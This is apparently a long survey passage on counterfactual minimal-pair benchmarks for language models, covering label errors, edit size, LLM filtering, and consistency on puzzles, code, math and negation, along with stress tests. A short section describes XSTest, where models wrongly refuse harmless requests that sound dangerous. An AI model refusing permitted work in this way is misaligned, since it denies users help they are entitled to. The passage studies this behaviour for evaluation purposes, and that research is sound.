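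Workers gave the original label to 11.8% of the human edits and 6.7% of DISCO's. DISCO's edits more often changed the label to the wrong one. Of its edits meant to turn entailment into contradiction, 97.55% were no longer entailment, but only 78.53% were contradictions and 19% were neutral. Of those meant to turn neutral items into contradictions, 76.20% succeeded and the rest were still neutral. Human editors were least successful at turning contradictions into neutral items, with a success rate of 73.42%.

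These errors limit the consistency score that even a perfect model can get. Suppose all the original labels are right but 17.45% of the edited ones are wrong. A perfect model answers every item correctly but still fails each pair that has a wrong label, so its measured consistency is 82.55%. Its measured accuracy is 91.3%, because half of the items are originals. Wrong labels on the edited versions therefore lower consistency twice as much as accuracy. If 5% of the original labels were also wrong, independently of the edits, the model's consistency would drop to 78.4%. The effect is greater in larger sets. If each set had a correctly labeled original and four edited versions, with independent errors in 17.45% of the edited labels, a perfect model's consistency would be 46%.

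A wrong label can also give a worse model a higher score. If an edit was supposed to produce a contradiction but left the item neutral, and the item is still labeled a contradiction, a model that predicts contradiction from the changed phrase alone is marked correct, while one that correctly predicts neutral is marked wrong.

The ceiling doesn't apply equally to the three sets of test pairs that Chen and colleagues used. Three workers relabeled each edited item in two of the sets, and the majority answer became the gold label. One of these sets starts from the "hard" part of SNLI, where a classifier that can't see the premise fails, and the other from WANLI, a dataset of NLI items that GPT-3 wrote and crowd workers labeled. The third set consists of Kaushik and colleagues' human edits with their existing labels, so a perfect model might score only about 83% on it.

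That estimate is rough and probably too low, since the people doing the check make mistakes too. If each of three workers is right 85% of the time, independently, a majority of them would confirm only 94% of the labels in a flawlessly labeled dataset, and a result of 82.55% would mean that about 88% of the labels were right. Kaushik and colleagues' items had already passed a check by three workers, and more than one in six then failed a second one. Some of those failures must be ordinary disagreement about what follows from a caption, which was also common in the original SNLI. A figure for unedited SNLI items would have shown how many, but Chen and colleagues don't give one.

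Relabeling can also leave pairs in which both members have the same label. These pairs measure invariance, so test builders should remove them or score them separately.

Gardner and colleagues checked their labels for four datasets by having team members who hadn't written the edits answer at least 100 originals and one edited version of each.

| Dataset | Task | Human score, originals | Human score, edited versions |
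|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Is a film review positive? | 94.3 | 93.9 |
| PERSPECTRUM | Does an argument support a claim? | 91.5 | 90.3 |
| Quoref | Questions that require working out who a pronoun refers to | 95.2 | 88.4 |
| ROPES | Applying a background passage to a new situation | 76.0 | 73.0 |

The experts did about as well on the edited versions as on the originals, except perhaps in Quoref, where their scores fell 6.8 points. With only about 100 items, part of that drop could be chance. Bad labels are therefore unlikely to explain the much larger drops that models showed on the same edits. But the experts' ROPES scores were low on both versions. Consistency can't exceed the lower of the two accuracies, so the experts could have been at most 73% consistent on ROPES, and a model's score there shouldn't be compared with 100%.

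### How small are the edits?

Kaushik and colleagues had two editors for each film review, so they could test whether both changed the same words, as careful editors would if a single word decided the label. Kaushik and colleagues marked every position where an editor replaced or inserted something, then calculated the Jaccard similarity, the number of positions both editors changed divided by the number at least one of them changed. The average was 25.5%. Two editors who each change ten places and have four in common would score 4/16, or 25%. The overlap was 41.6% for reviews of up to 50 words and punctuation marks, and 16.2% for the longest reviews.

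Low overlap doesn't prove that the editors changed too much, because reviews usually express an opinion several times and there are many ways to reverse it. Workers swapped adjectives, changed "3 stars" to "8 stars", put quotation marks around "realistic" to suggest sarcasm, and turned a world that "is fantastic" into one that "is supposed to be fantastic". But low overlap does show that the edited words aren't the only part of the review that determines its label. They are one sufficient set of changes among many, and a model that passes with one editor's version could fail with the other's.

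The text that editors leave unchanged can also contain shortcuts. Kaushik and colleagues deleted the edited passages from the training reviews and trained classifiers on what was left. Three simple classifiers still predicted the original sentiment of complete test reviews with 58% to 60% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, while two larger models did no better than guessing. Kaushik and colleagues point out that the remaining text is compatible with either label, which would make these predictions spurious. Some of the unedited text may also express real opinion. One of Gardner and colleagues' expert revisions changes "the greatest film I saw in 2002" to "the most horrendous film I saw in 2002" but still ends by crediting the film with real freedom of speech.

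To test whether revised text is recognizable, Kaushik and colleagues trained three classifiers to tell revisions from originals. Two were simple word-based methods, a support vector machine (SVM) and naive Bayes, and the third was BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018.

| | Film reviews | SNLI, revised premise | SNLI, revised hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choosing the larger class | 50.0% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
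| SVM | 67.4% | 46.6% | 51.0% |
| Naive Bayes | 69.2% | 66.7% | 66.6% |
| BERT | 77.3% | 64.8% | 69.7% |

The film reviews clearly carry traces of editing. BERT, reading one review at a time, correctly classified more than three in four as original or revised. The SNLI results look better, but the table can't show that those edits are undetectable. Kaushik and colleagues note that BERT and naive Bayes stay within about three points of the baseline, but accuracy is a weak measure here because there are two revisions for every original. A classifier that recognized 65% of the originals and 65% of the revisions would be detecting something, yet it would score lower than one that calls everything revised.

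Traces of editing matter because a pair is supposed to act as a causal intervention. An intervention changes one variable and leaves alone everything that doesn't depend on it, so any change in the outcome must come from that variable. If an edit alters style or length along with meaning, a model that responds correctly may be responding to any of these changes.

One of Kaushik and colleagues' examples has this problem. The premise describes a woman washing dishes on a river bank. A worker changed the hypothesis from "A woman washes dishes in the river while camping", which is neutral, to "A woman washes dishes in the river", which is entailed. The edit removes the unsupported detail about camping but also shortens the sentence. Since neutral hypotheses in SNLI tend to be longer, a model that judged by length could get both versions right without reading the premise. A control edit could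 test for this by changing the hypothesis to "A woman washes dishes while camping", which is even shorter but still neutral. A model that switched to entailment on this version would be relying on length.

Editing the premise instead rules out shortcuts that use only the hypothesis, but not those that compare the two sentences. In the wheelchair example, the original premise contains all the content words of "There is an elderly woman in a crowd", and changing "woman" to "person" removes one of them. A crude rule that answers "entailment" when all the words are there and "neutral" otherwise gets the pair right without using the fact that a person may be a man. DISCO's rules against negation words and heavy word overlap remove some edits of this kind, but they also remove some good ones.

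DISCO confines each edit to one phrase but does not limit how much that phrase can change. By a measure of the distance between two datasets, its edits are further from the originals than human edits are (240 compared with 180). Chen and colleagues consider this an advantage because varied examples contain more information for training. In a test pair, however, the greater distance may mean that more than the label has changed. iFlip involves a similar trade-off, since it raised the share of changed predictions by 78.8% on average compared with earlier methods but lowered the similarity between original and edited text by about 5%.

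Expert edits aren't always minimal either. In a sample of 100 edits that Gardner and colleagues made to the DROP reading test, 38% added reasoning steps to the question. One Quoref edit changes a question about a person's name into one about the name of that person's father. A model that gets the original right and the edited version wrong may understand both the passage and the change but be unable to carry out the extra step. Its failure is real, but it isn't good evidence that the model used a shortcut.

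### What happens when a model does the checking?

Another problem with DISCO's filter is that the items a model rejects may be the ones that models find difficult. Tang and Qu (2026) tested this in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, using pairs for a different task. Each pair has two sentences, one of which is supposed to be more acceptable in grammar or usage, and a model gets the pair right if it assigns that sentence the higher probability. The model doesn't have to label each sentence separately, as it does in NLI.

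The study used 348 English pairs from BLiMP, a collection of grammatical minimal pairs, with about 20 human judgments per pair, and 1,693 Quebec French pairs with 12 judgments each. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a Google model, rated every sentence from 1 to 5, and the filter removed a pair if the supposedly better sentence didn't get the higher rating. The accuracy of ten open models rose by 5.6 points after filtering, while removing the same number of pairs at random changed it by 0.0.

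The 5.6 points come almost entirely from the French data, which had about 94% of the weight in the average. Mean accuracy rose from 81.9% to 87.8% on the French data and from 78.1% to 80.2% on BLiMP. Some increase is legitimate, because removing wrong labels should raise scores. Tang and Qu therefore separately removed the pairs whose labels at least half of the human judges didn't support. On BLiMP this also gave 80.2%, so filtering with a language model raised accuracy no more than filtering by human judgment. On the French data it gave 84.4%, which leaves 3.4 points that better labels can't account for.

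The French filter removed 426 pairs, including 341 whose labels native speakers had supported. It kept 27 of the 112 pairs whose labels they had not supported. In one wrongly removed pair, 92% of the judges preferred the intended French word, "copinages", to the borrowed "plugs", but only two of the ten models did. Across both datasets, pairs that the filter rejected and people accepted were 18.9 points harder for the models than pairs that both accepted. Pairs that a single human judge rejected were also harder, by 13.7 points, so part of the effect is ordinary difficulty, but the gap for the filter was significantly larger.

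Tang and Qu repeated the study on 756 Dutch pairs, with the procedure fixed in advance. Filtering with a language model raised accuracy by 1.6 points more than random removal did, but by about as much as human filtering. So the evidence that a language model inflates scores more than human checking would comes from one dataset, on which the human judges weren't very reliable.

Because most labels are right, a checker can agree with people on nearly all pairs and still miss most of the labeling errors. When language models chose the better sentence in each BLiMP pair, they agreed with the human majority about 94% to 95% of the time, more often than a panel of five people did. But they caught only 9% to 20% of the pairs with unsupported labels, while a single person caught 47%.

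These results don't show how much DISCO's filter would inflate an NLI score, but the same selection could occur there, because the filter keeps edits whose new label a model already assigns a high probability. Having people relabel the surviving pairs would correct their labels but wouldn't restore the difficult pairs that the filter discarded. Tang and Qu recommend sending pairs that a model rejects to human judges instead of deleting them.

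## How consistent have models been?

In 2020, Gardner and colleagues trained a strong model on the original training data for each of their ten datasets, then tested it on the ordinary test set and on the experts' edits. Every model scored lower on the edits, and most scored far lower when a set counted only if every answer in it was right. The table gives six of the ten results.

| Dataset | Task | Original test | Edited versions | Consistency |
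|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Is a film review positive? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| PERSPECTRUM | Does an argument support a claim? | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| MATRES | Which of two events came first? | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| NLVR2 | Is a sentence true of two photographs? | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| DROP | Questions that need counting, sorting or arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| English parsing | Does a prepositional phrase belong to a verb or a noun? | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

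Not all the scores in the first two columns are accuracies. DROP answers get partial credit if they share words with the correct one, and the parsing scores count only the attachments that the experts altered. Film reviews, PERSPECTRUM and parsing have one edit per set, while the other three average between 1.5 and 2, which lowers their consistency.

The parser's score stands out because the same type of parser gets 95.7% on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of analysed sentences. Most attachments in ordinary text are easy or follow a common pattern, so a test on such text was unlikely to reveal the weakness.

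A model can fail an edited item because it misses the edit and answers the original question, or because it registers the edit but the new question is harder. Only the first suggests a shortcut. The expert scores given earlier help to separate the two. Between the original and edited versions, the models lost 9.6 points on film reviews (experts lost 0.4), 4.6 on PERSPECTRUM (experts 1.2) and 15.2 on ROPES (experts 3.0), so extra difficulty can explain only a small part of these drops. On Quoref, where the model lost 15.1 points and the experts 6.8, it might explain almost half.

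The experts didn't test themselves on DROP or parsing, but Gardner and colleagues did break down the model's DROP score by the kind of edit. The model scored 67.5 on questions with added reasoning steps and only 47.3 on questions where the order of events had been changed. If difficulty were the main problem, the added steps should have lowered the score more. Many of the event questions ask which of two things happened first, so 47.3 is about what guessing would score. In the original data, the answer usually follows the order in which the passage mentions the events. A model that had learned to rely on that order would do badly once it changed.

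### One error per failed pair

Román Jaimes ran a more recent test of this kind, on NLI, in December 2025. The model was ELECTRA-Small, a compact relative of BERT that scored 89.4% on ordinary SNLI items. The test pairs started from 468 items whose hypotheses contain phrases that strongly predict a label, such as "nobody is". GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, rewrote each premise to change the label and left the hypothesis unchanged. In one pair, the hypothesis is "The boys are outside", and the new premise has the boys jumping on a trampoline inside.

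On these pairs, the model had 81.6% accuracy and 63.5% consistency. Accuracy is measured over both members of every pair, 936 inputs in all, so the model got 764 inputs right and got both members right in 297 of the 468 pairs. The lowest consistency possible with 764 right answers is 63.2%, or 296 pairs. Of the 171 pairs the model failed, 170 had one error and one had two. If the errors had fallen at random among the inputs, about 16 pairs would have had two.

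A model that relied on the hypothesis would produce this pattern, because the two members of each pair have the same hypothesis but different labels. Román Jaimes trained a hypothesis-only classifier, which gives both members the same answer and so cannot get both right. Its consistency was therefore 0.0%. Its accuracy was 49.3%, just below the maximum possible 50%, because its answer matched one of the two labels in all but seven pairs.

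Wrong labels on the edited versions would produce the same pattern, however. Two language models had to approve each edit, under instructions to treat any person, object or animal that the premise doesn't mention as absent from the scene. Under that rule, a hypothesis about an unmentioned dog is a contradiction, but many SNLI workers would have called it neutral. There may be few such cases, because the instructions for writing the edits were stricter and required scenes that make the hypothesis physically impossible. Román Jaimes also checked the test pairs by hand but gives no error rate.

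Further training on 14,631 generated pairs raised accuracy on the test pairs to 90.4% and consistency to 81.0%. By the same arithmetic, the number of pairs with one error fell from 170 to 88, and one pair still had two errors.

### Familiar puzzles with new answers

ELECTRA-Small is tiny by current standards. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 tested much larger models on small edits, but their main figures are for related measures rather than consistency itself.

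Famous puzzles probably appear many times in the training data of large language models, so the models may be able to answer them from memory. To test this, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, wrote 149 altered versions of 25 well-known puzzles, with different answers. They tried to make the new versions as trivial as possible. In one original puzzle, three ants at the corners of a triangle each choose a direction at random and walk along the edges. They avoid a head-on collision only if all three choose the same direction, so the chance of a collision is 3/4. In the altered version, all the ants choose clockwise and can't collide. The GPT, Gemini and Claude models in the published example all answered 3/4.

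The six commercial models, in versions released between October 2024 and May 2025, got the following scores on the altered puzzles. Three people judged the answers.

| Model | Right answers out of 149 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 89 | 59.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 87 | 58.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 81 | 54.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 72 | 48.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 69 | 46.3% |
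| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 44 | 29.5% |

Five small open models each got between 33 and 74 puzzles right. The best of them, Qwen 2.5 7B, got 30 more right than GPT-4o, which suggests that general ability isn't the only thing that affects the score.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues describe accuracy on the unaltered puzzles as near-perfect but give no figure. If that accuracy was close to 100%, consistency on pairs of an original puzzle and one altered version would be close to the accuracy in the table. A score that required a model to solve a puzzle and all of its roughly six variants would be lower.

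Difficulty is unlikely to explain these failures, because the edits were meant to make the puzzles easier. A model that can work out the odds for three ants choosing at random can surely handle three ants going the same way. Models may have overlooked the edits, but at least one detected the edit and treated it as a wording error. The altered puzzle says that the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", and the model wrote that it was interpreting this as "randomly pick a direction". That was fairly reasonable, given how odd the phrase is.

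Some of the official answers are debatable too. In another puzzle, a condemned man must choose between a room "full of fireplace of raging fires", a room of armed shooters and a room of lions that haven't eaten for three days. The official answer is the first room, apparently because the fire is in a fireplace. The models answered with the lions' room, which is correct in the traditional version because the lions have starved to death. Three days without food wouldn't kill a lion, so the models were clearly repeating the traditional answer, but many people would also reject the official one. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues say that humans did significantly better than the models, but again give no number, so it isn't clear how far 59.7% is below a realistic ceiling.

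Changing the prompt gave some evidence about why the models failed. The new prompt told them to read the problem twice, avoid memorized solutions and unstated assumptions, and check the answer against the question. The five open models improved by 4.7 to 10.1 points and the commercial ones by about 10%, though most of the failures remained. Since the prompt contained no information about any puzzle, at least some of the failures came from how the models approached the text, not from an inability to solve the puzzles.

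The study also compared each company's reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, with one that doesn't. Of the puzzles that only one of the two OpenAI models solved, o3 solved 48 and GPT-4o solved 3. The split was 33 to 18 for Google's models and 37 to 25 for Anthropic's. The difference between Anthropic's models could easily be chance (McNemar's test, p ≈ 0.16). The test treats the 149 puzzles as independent, but they are variants of only 25, so all three comparisons are less certain than they look.

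### Reusing the old program

Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, looked for the same behaviour in programming. They took 50 problems from LeetCode, a website for practising coding interviews, and changed single words that should alter the task, such as "max" to "min". Claude Sonnet 4 chose each word, and the edits accumulated over up to ten steps. Six models wrote programs for the edited problems: GPT-4.1, o4-mini-high, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4 with and without its reasoning mode.

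Ismailov and Asanova took the unusual step of running every program on the tests for the original problem, so a pass means the model probably wrote the old solution. After the one-word edits, 46% of the programs still passed. The other 54% are the basis for the claim that only about half of the answers react to an edit that changes the task.

This measures whether a model changed its program, not whether the new program is correct, so the difficulty of the edited problem matters much less. Changing "shortest" to "longest" can turn an easy problem about routes through a network into a very hard one, but a model that attempts the harder problem and fails still counts as having reacted. Careless mistakes also count as reactions, and the models failed about 8% to 15% of the problems even before any edit. Among problems they could solve, then, roughly half of the answers to the edited versions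 were still acceptable for the old task.

Some of those passes may be legitimate. Ismailov and Asanova acknowledge that an edited problem may be compatible with the original tests, so a correct new program would pass them. They recommend writing new tests for each edited problem, which would show how many answers were right.

The rest of the prompt also affects the results. LeetCode supplies the first line of the program, including a descriptive function name, and the edits left that line unchanged. A model might therefore be given a request for the minimum above a function with "max" in its name. When Ismailov and Asanova replaced the name with the neutral word "solved", the share of programs that passed the old tests fell from 46% to 34%. So conflicting instructions caused part of the apparent insensitivity, but not all of it. A human programmer might also have trusted the function name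 and taken the changed word for a typo.

According to the abstract, reasoning models are less sensitive to these edits than ordinary ones. The results don't really support this for the one-word changes. There, the reasoning models passed the old tests only 1.6 points more often, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. The gap was 4.0 points, and statistically significant, for a different edit that replaced a common word with obscure jargon. It is unclear whether such an edit should change the program. On one problem about counting runs of "non-space characters", the edits changed "characters" to "phonemes" and then "morphemes", and every model still split the text at spaces.

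### When the edited problem is harder

Mathematics problems let researchers study the two kinds of failure separately, because some edits change the numbers but not the solution method, while others make the method fail. MATH-Perturb (Huang et al., 2025) applies both kinds of edit to problems from the most difficult level of MATH, a widely used collection. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) describes the simple edits as minor changes that don't affect the solution method, and the hard edits as changes after which the original method no longer works.

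Suppose the original question is how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 7. Dividing 100 by 7 and rounding down gives 14. A simple edit changes the 7 to a 9, and the same method gives 11. A harder edit could ask how many of the numbers have digits that add up to 7. The answer is 8, but division no longer helps find it. A model that answers 14 to this last question has probably repeated the old solution, while one that answers 9 has probably understood the question and miscounted. Both models fail the pair, so telling them apart requires looking at their wrong answers.

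*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) cites the lower scores on MATH-Perturb as a reason to worry about memorization. A drop on the simple edits would be good evidence of memorization, since the method is the same and the model has already used it successfully, but only if the new numbers are about as easy to work with as the old ones. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* mentions a study in which models did worse with larger numbers. A drop on the hard edits is much weaker evidence, because some of those problems are harder for anyone.

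*RIDE* (2025) rewrites competition problems solely to make them harder. It uses item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates a question's difficulty from who answers it correctly. On average, models lost 21.73% of their original score, and even GPT-5's score fell. Harder problems should lower scores anyway, so this result can't show that the models relied on memory or missed the changes.

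Averages of relative losses can also be misleading on small tests. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score fell from 16.67% to 3.33% on problems from AIME 2024, an American math competition with 30 problems. This counts as an 80% loss, but the model went from five right answers to one.

### Negation

Removing or adding a negation is one of the smallest edits that can reverse an answer. The CondaQA dataset has 14,182 questions about negated passages, according to *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025). *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (Tan and Blanco, 2026) reports newer results on CondaQA, along with some earlier ones for comparison. The middle columns of the table show how often a model answered correctly on both the original passage and one edited version.

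| Model | Accuracy | Original and paraphrase | Original and changed scope | All four versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 46.8% | 44.9% | 16.0% | 2.2% |
| text-davinci-002 (OpenAI) | 54.0% | 55.5% | 29.9% | 16.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B (Meta) | 58.9% | 62.5% | 30.1% | 14.8% |
| UnifiedQA-v2-large | 66.7% | 64.0% | 43.7% | 30.2% |

BERT got both the original and the paraphrase right almost as often as it got any single question right, so it must have given the same answer to both nearly every time. When the edit changed what the negation applied to, it got both right only 16.0% of the time, compared with about 22% if its errors were randomly distributed. A model that tends to repeat its answer regardless of the edit would produce both results.

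Llama 3.2 3B, which was not trained on CondaQA, has a milder version of the same pattern. It scored 30.1% on changed scope, below the roughly 35% that random placement would give, and under 29% when the edit removed the negation. These comparisons use each model's overall accuracy, which may differ from its accuracy on a particular kind of passage. All four models are small or old, so the table is a poor guide to the best current systems.

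Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, tested newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. They built 105,048 pairs from six existing benchmarks by inserting "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" into a question. One pair is "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?". The models answered the two questions separately. The main score is how often a model that answered the original question correctly gave a different answer to the negated one.

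| Model | Accuracy on originals | Answer changed after negation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3% | 28.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B (Google) | 32.6% | 39.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | 44.8% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3% | 48.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3% | 60.3% |

GPT-5.6 Luna therefore repeated its original answer about half the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 about two times in five. For both commercial models, about 95% of the changed answers were of the right kind, such as another city. Multiplying the three rates gives a consistency of about 24% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 31% for Claude Sonnet 5. These estimates are approximate because the rates are averages over six benchmarks, and because they count any changed answer of the right kind as correct.

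Low accuracy on the original questions accounts for much of this, since it limits consistency to 52% and 54% before any negation. The share of changed answers better measures the edit's effect, but each model's share covers only the questions it got right. Gemma 3 27B's small lead over Claude Sonnet 5 could therefore be partly due to an easier set of questions.

This study controls for difficulty better than most. The negated question requires no knowledge beyond the original, because almost any other city is a correct answer, and the score excludes questions that the model couldn't answer originally. Yoon and colleagues also found that the six open models repeated an answer more often when they were more confident in it. If the negated questions were simply too hard, we would expect models to repeat answers most often when they were least confident.

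A repeated answer may not always mean that the model failed to process the word "not". People rarely ask what isn't the capital of Spain, and a model trained to be helpful might treat the wording as a mistake. Yoon and colleagues removed ungrammatical and ambiguous questions, about a sixth of the total, but a grammatical, unambiguous question can still be strange. Results also varied widely between benchmarks, which a single average hides. Claude Sonnet 5 changed 73.7% of its answers on one set of questions about images but only 34.9% on a set of reasoning problems.

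The models also gave certain answers to negated questions especially often, and they changed their answer much less often when the original answer was one of these. For example, if a model usually answers "What is not the capital of…?" with Paris, it will usually be right for Spain and wrong for France. Some of the successes in the table may therefore come from a model giving its most common answer where that answer happens to be acceptable.

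### Paired refusal tests

Safety researchers use a similar design to study when models refuse requests. XSTest, a test set from 2023, contains harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process, and contrasting requests that are harmful. A model that refuses anything containing the word "kill" wrongly refuses the harmless request, while a model that never refuses wrongly answers the harmful one.

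A model's refusal rates for the two kinds of request limit the range of its possible consistency scores but, like accuracy, don't determine the score. Unlike the gold labels in NLI or arithmetic, the gold label here depends on a policy about what a model should refuse. Developers can reasonably disagree about borderline cases, so a model may fail a pair because it follows a different policy rather than because it missed the edit.

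## What do stress tests and out-of-distribution sets add?

A consistency score covers only the shortcuts that its pairs expose, so researchers often report two other kinds of test with it. A stress test targets one known shortcut or weakness. An out-of-distribution (OOD) set contains items collected differently from the training data. Chen and colleagues used ten such sets in the DISCO experiment, most of them from a suite that Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) assembled in *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference*.

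### Items that defeat a shortcut

Two of the sets test whether a model relies on the hypothesis alone. One contains the "hard" SNLI test items described earlier, which a classifier that sees only the hypothesis gets wrong. The other has 371 items from MultiNLI, which uses the same three labels as SNLI but takes its sentences from many kinds of writing instead of photo captions. In each of these 371 items, a pattern in the hypothesis points to the wrong label. For example, "nobody" usually signals a contradiction, but "Nobody was in the office" follows from "The office was empty".

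A model that reads both sentences can still take a shortcut, such as comparing words while ignoring their order. A third set therefore contains 656 items that strongly mislead a simple classifier of this kind.

HANS, which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) introduced in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, targets three more specific shortcuts.

| The model assumes that a premise entails... | Premise | Hypothesis that doesn't follow |
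|---|---|---|
| anything made up of its words | The actor was paid by the judge. | The actor paid the judge. |
| any unbroken stretch of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| any complete clause or phrase within it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

These assumptions are attractive because they usually work. In MultiNLI's training data, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 items that support the first one and 261 that contradict it. They used templates to generate 30,000 test items, half following the assumptions and half violating them. A model that always relies on the assumptions would score 50%. The four models they tested came close to this, since all of them labeled nearly every entailed item correctly and most scored below 10% on the rest. BERT did somewhat better on a few types. It correctly labeled 39% of pairs like "The actor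 and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", but 0% of pairs that swap subject and object.

"The judge was paid by the actor" does entail "The actor paid the judge", so it forms a minimal counterfactual pair with the first premise in the table. HANS scores the items in such pairs separately, and its overall accuracy can overstate how well a model does. A model that scores 70% may have got all the entailed items right but only 40% of the others.

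### Edits that shouldn't matter

Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, sorted the errors of a leading model into nine types and wrote programs to create test items for six of them. Their distraction tests add a phrase that is true in any situation, so the label stays the same. One test adds "and true is true" to the hypothesis. Another adds "and false is not true", where "not" is a word that models associate with contradiction. A third adds "and true is true" to the premise five times. The noise test misspells a word, such as "teh" for "the".

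The best of their six models scored 74.2% on ordinary MultiNLI items. Its score fell to 39.5% when the hypothesis ended in "and false is not true", which is not far above the 33% expected from guessing. On the other three tests it scored between 47% and 51%. People had much less trouble, agreeing with the gold labels 91% of the time when the hypothesis ended in "and true is true" and 85% of the time when the premise was lengthened.

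A low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model can't handle the edit, because the model may never have seen sentences this unnatural. *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (2019) checks for this by training the model on a small number of stress items and testing it again. This eliminated the drop for the two phrases added to the hypothesis, so the original training data was probably at fault. It brought no significant improvement for misspellings and lengthened premises, which suggests a weakness in the model itself.

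### Word meanings, swapped sentences and new sources

In another of Naik and colleagues' tests, the answer depends on a single word. For example, "I hate the Cinderella story" contradicts "I love the Cinderella story". The model that scored 74.2% on ordinary items got only 15.1% of these right. A model that takes shared words as a sign of entailment would be expected to score this far below guessing. Liu and colleagues combined these items with similar ones into a lexical inference set.

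A logical inference set swaps the premise and hypothesis of MultiNLI items. The swap doesn't change whether the two sentences contradict each other. But a model that predicts contradiction from the word "nobody" only when it appears in the hypothesis may change its answer after the swap.

Chen and colleagues' OOD sets test whether what a model learned from captions works on other data. MNLI-hard consists of about 9,100 MultiNLI items that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. One part uses the same genres as MultiNLI's training data, and the other uses different ones. Restricting the test to hard items matters because crowd workers wrote MultiNLI's hypotheses in much the same way as SNLI's, so some of the same shortcuts work on the full dataset. QNLI, which is less similar to SNLI, pairs a question with a sentence, and the model must decide whether the sentence contains the answer. For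 example, "When did the bridge open?" paired with "The bridge carries six lanes of traffic" would be a negative item.

A good score on one of these sets is weak evidence of good scores on the others. Liu and colleagues trained BERT to avoid the word-overlap shortcut, which raised its HANS score from 63.8% to as much as 71.0% but lowered its score from 73.9% to 70.1% on the MultiNLI items with misleading hypotheses. Training it to avoid shortcuts based on sentence length lowered its HANS score to below 60%.

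### Ignoring edits and overreacting to them

A model should keep its answer on a distraction test and change it on a counterfactual pair, so a bad rule can do well on either one alone. Suppose the premise is "A man is sleeping" and the hypothesis is "A man is asleep". Inserting "not" into the premise turns entailment into contradiction. A model that ignores all edits fails this pair, but it correctly keeps its answer when the edit only adds "and true is true". A model that answers "contradiction" whenever the premise contains "not" gets the pair right, but it also wrongly answers "contradiction" for "A man is sleeping and false is not true".

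A test can catch the second model only if the label-preserving edit contains the same surface cue as the label-changing one, so adding "and true is true" wouldn't be enough. Bao and Fu (2025), in *Less Is More for Multi-Step Logical Reasoning of LLM Generalisation*, match the two edits well for logic problems. They delete either a redundant rule, which should leave the conclusion unchanged, or an essential one, without which the conclusion no longer follows.

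Computer vision researchers have studied the two failures more formally. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) call a change to an input *semantic* if it changes the correct label and *nuisance* if it doesn't. Earlier work on adversarial examples had shown that image classifiers react too strongly to nuisance changes. Jacobsen and colleagues showed that classifiers also react too weakly to semantic changes. The researchers could replace the visible content of an image without changing the network's probability for any of the 1,000 categories.

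Making a classifier less sensitive to small changes can make it more likely to miss changes that alter the correct label. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) examined a handwritten-digit classifier with a mathematical guarantee that its accuracy would stay at or above 87% if no pixel changed by more than a fixed amount. But the guarantee counted the original label as correct even when the altered image showed a different digit. One of the researchers altered 50 digits by hand within the limit, and the classifier's labels matched human readers' labels on only 12% of them, about the rate expected from guessing. Models with stronger protection against small changes generally did worse on such images.

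The problem came from defining a harmless edit by its size. A reliable replacement would be a measure of distance that always puts inputs with the same label closer together than inputs with different labels. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one is as hard as solving the task, because one could use it to classify any input by finding the nearest labeled example. Text presents the same problem, because replacing "woman" with "person" is as small an edit as replacing it with "lady". A model trained to ignore all one-word changes would do better on some stress tests and worse on counterfactual pairs. Training it to ignore only changes known to be irrelevant should be safer. When Tramèr and colleagues added small rotations and shifts to the training images, the protected classifiers agreed with people more often, though still less often than an unprotected one.

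### Stability in recent models

Comparing accuracy before and after a label-preserving edit can hide how many answers changed. Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, edited logic problems without changing the correct answers. Gemma 3 27B scored 81.2% on one set of problems and 82.1% after either one or two edits, but some of its answers went from right to wrong and about as many went from wrong to right. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) reports the same pattern for four models that answer questions about pathology slides. Paraphrasing the questions had no detectable effect on accuracy but changed 8% to 23% of the answers. If a model samples its answers, some of these changes would also occur when it gets the same question twice, so these tests need repeated runs of the unedited question for comparison.

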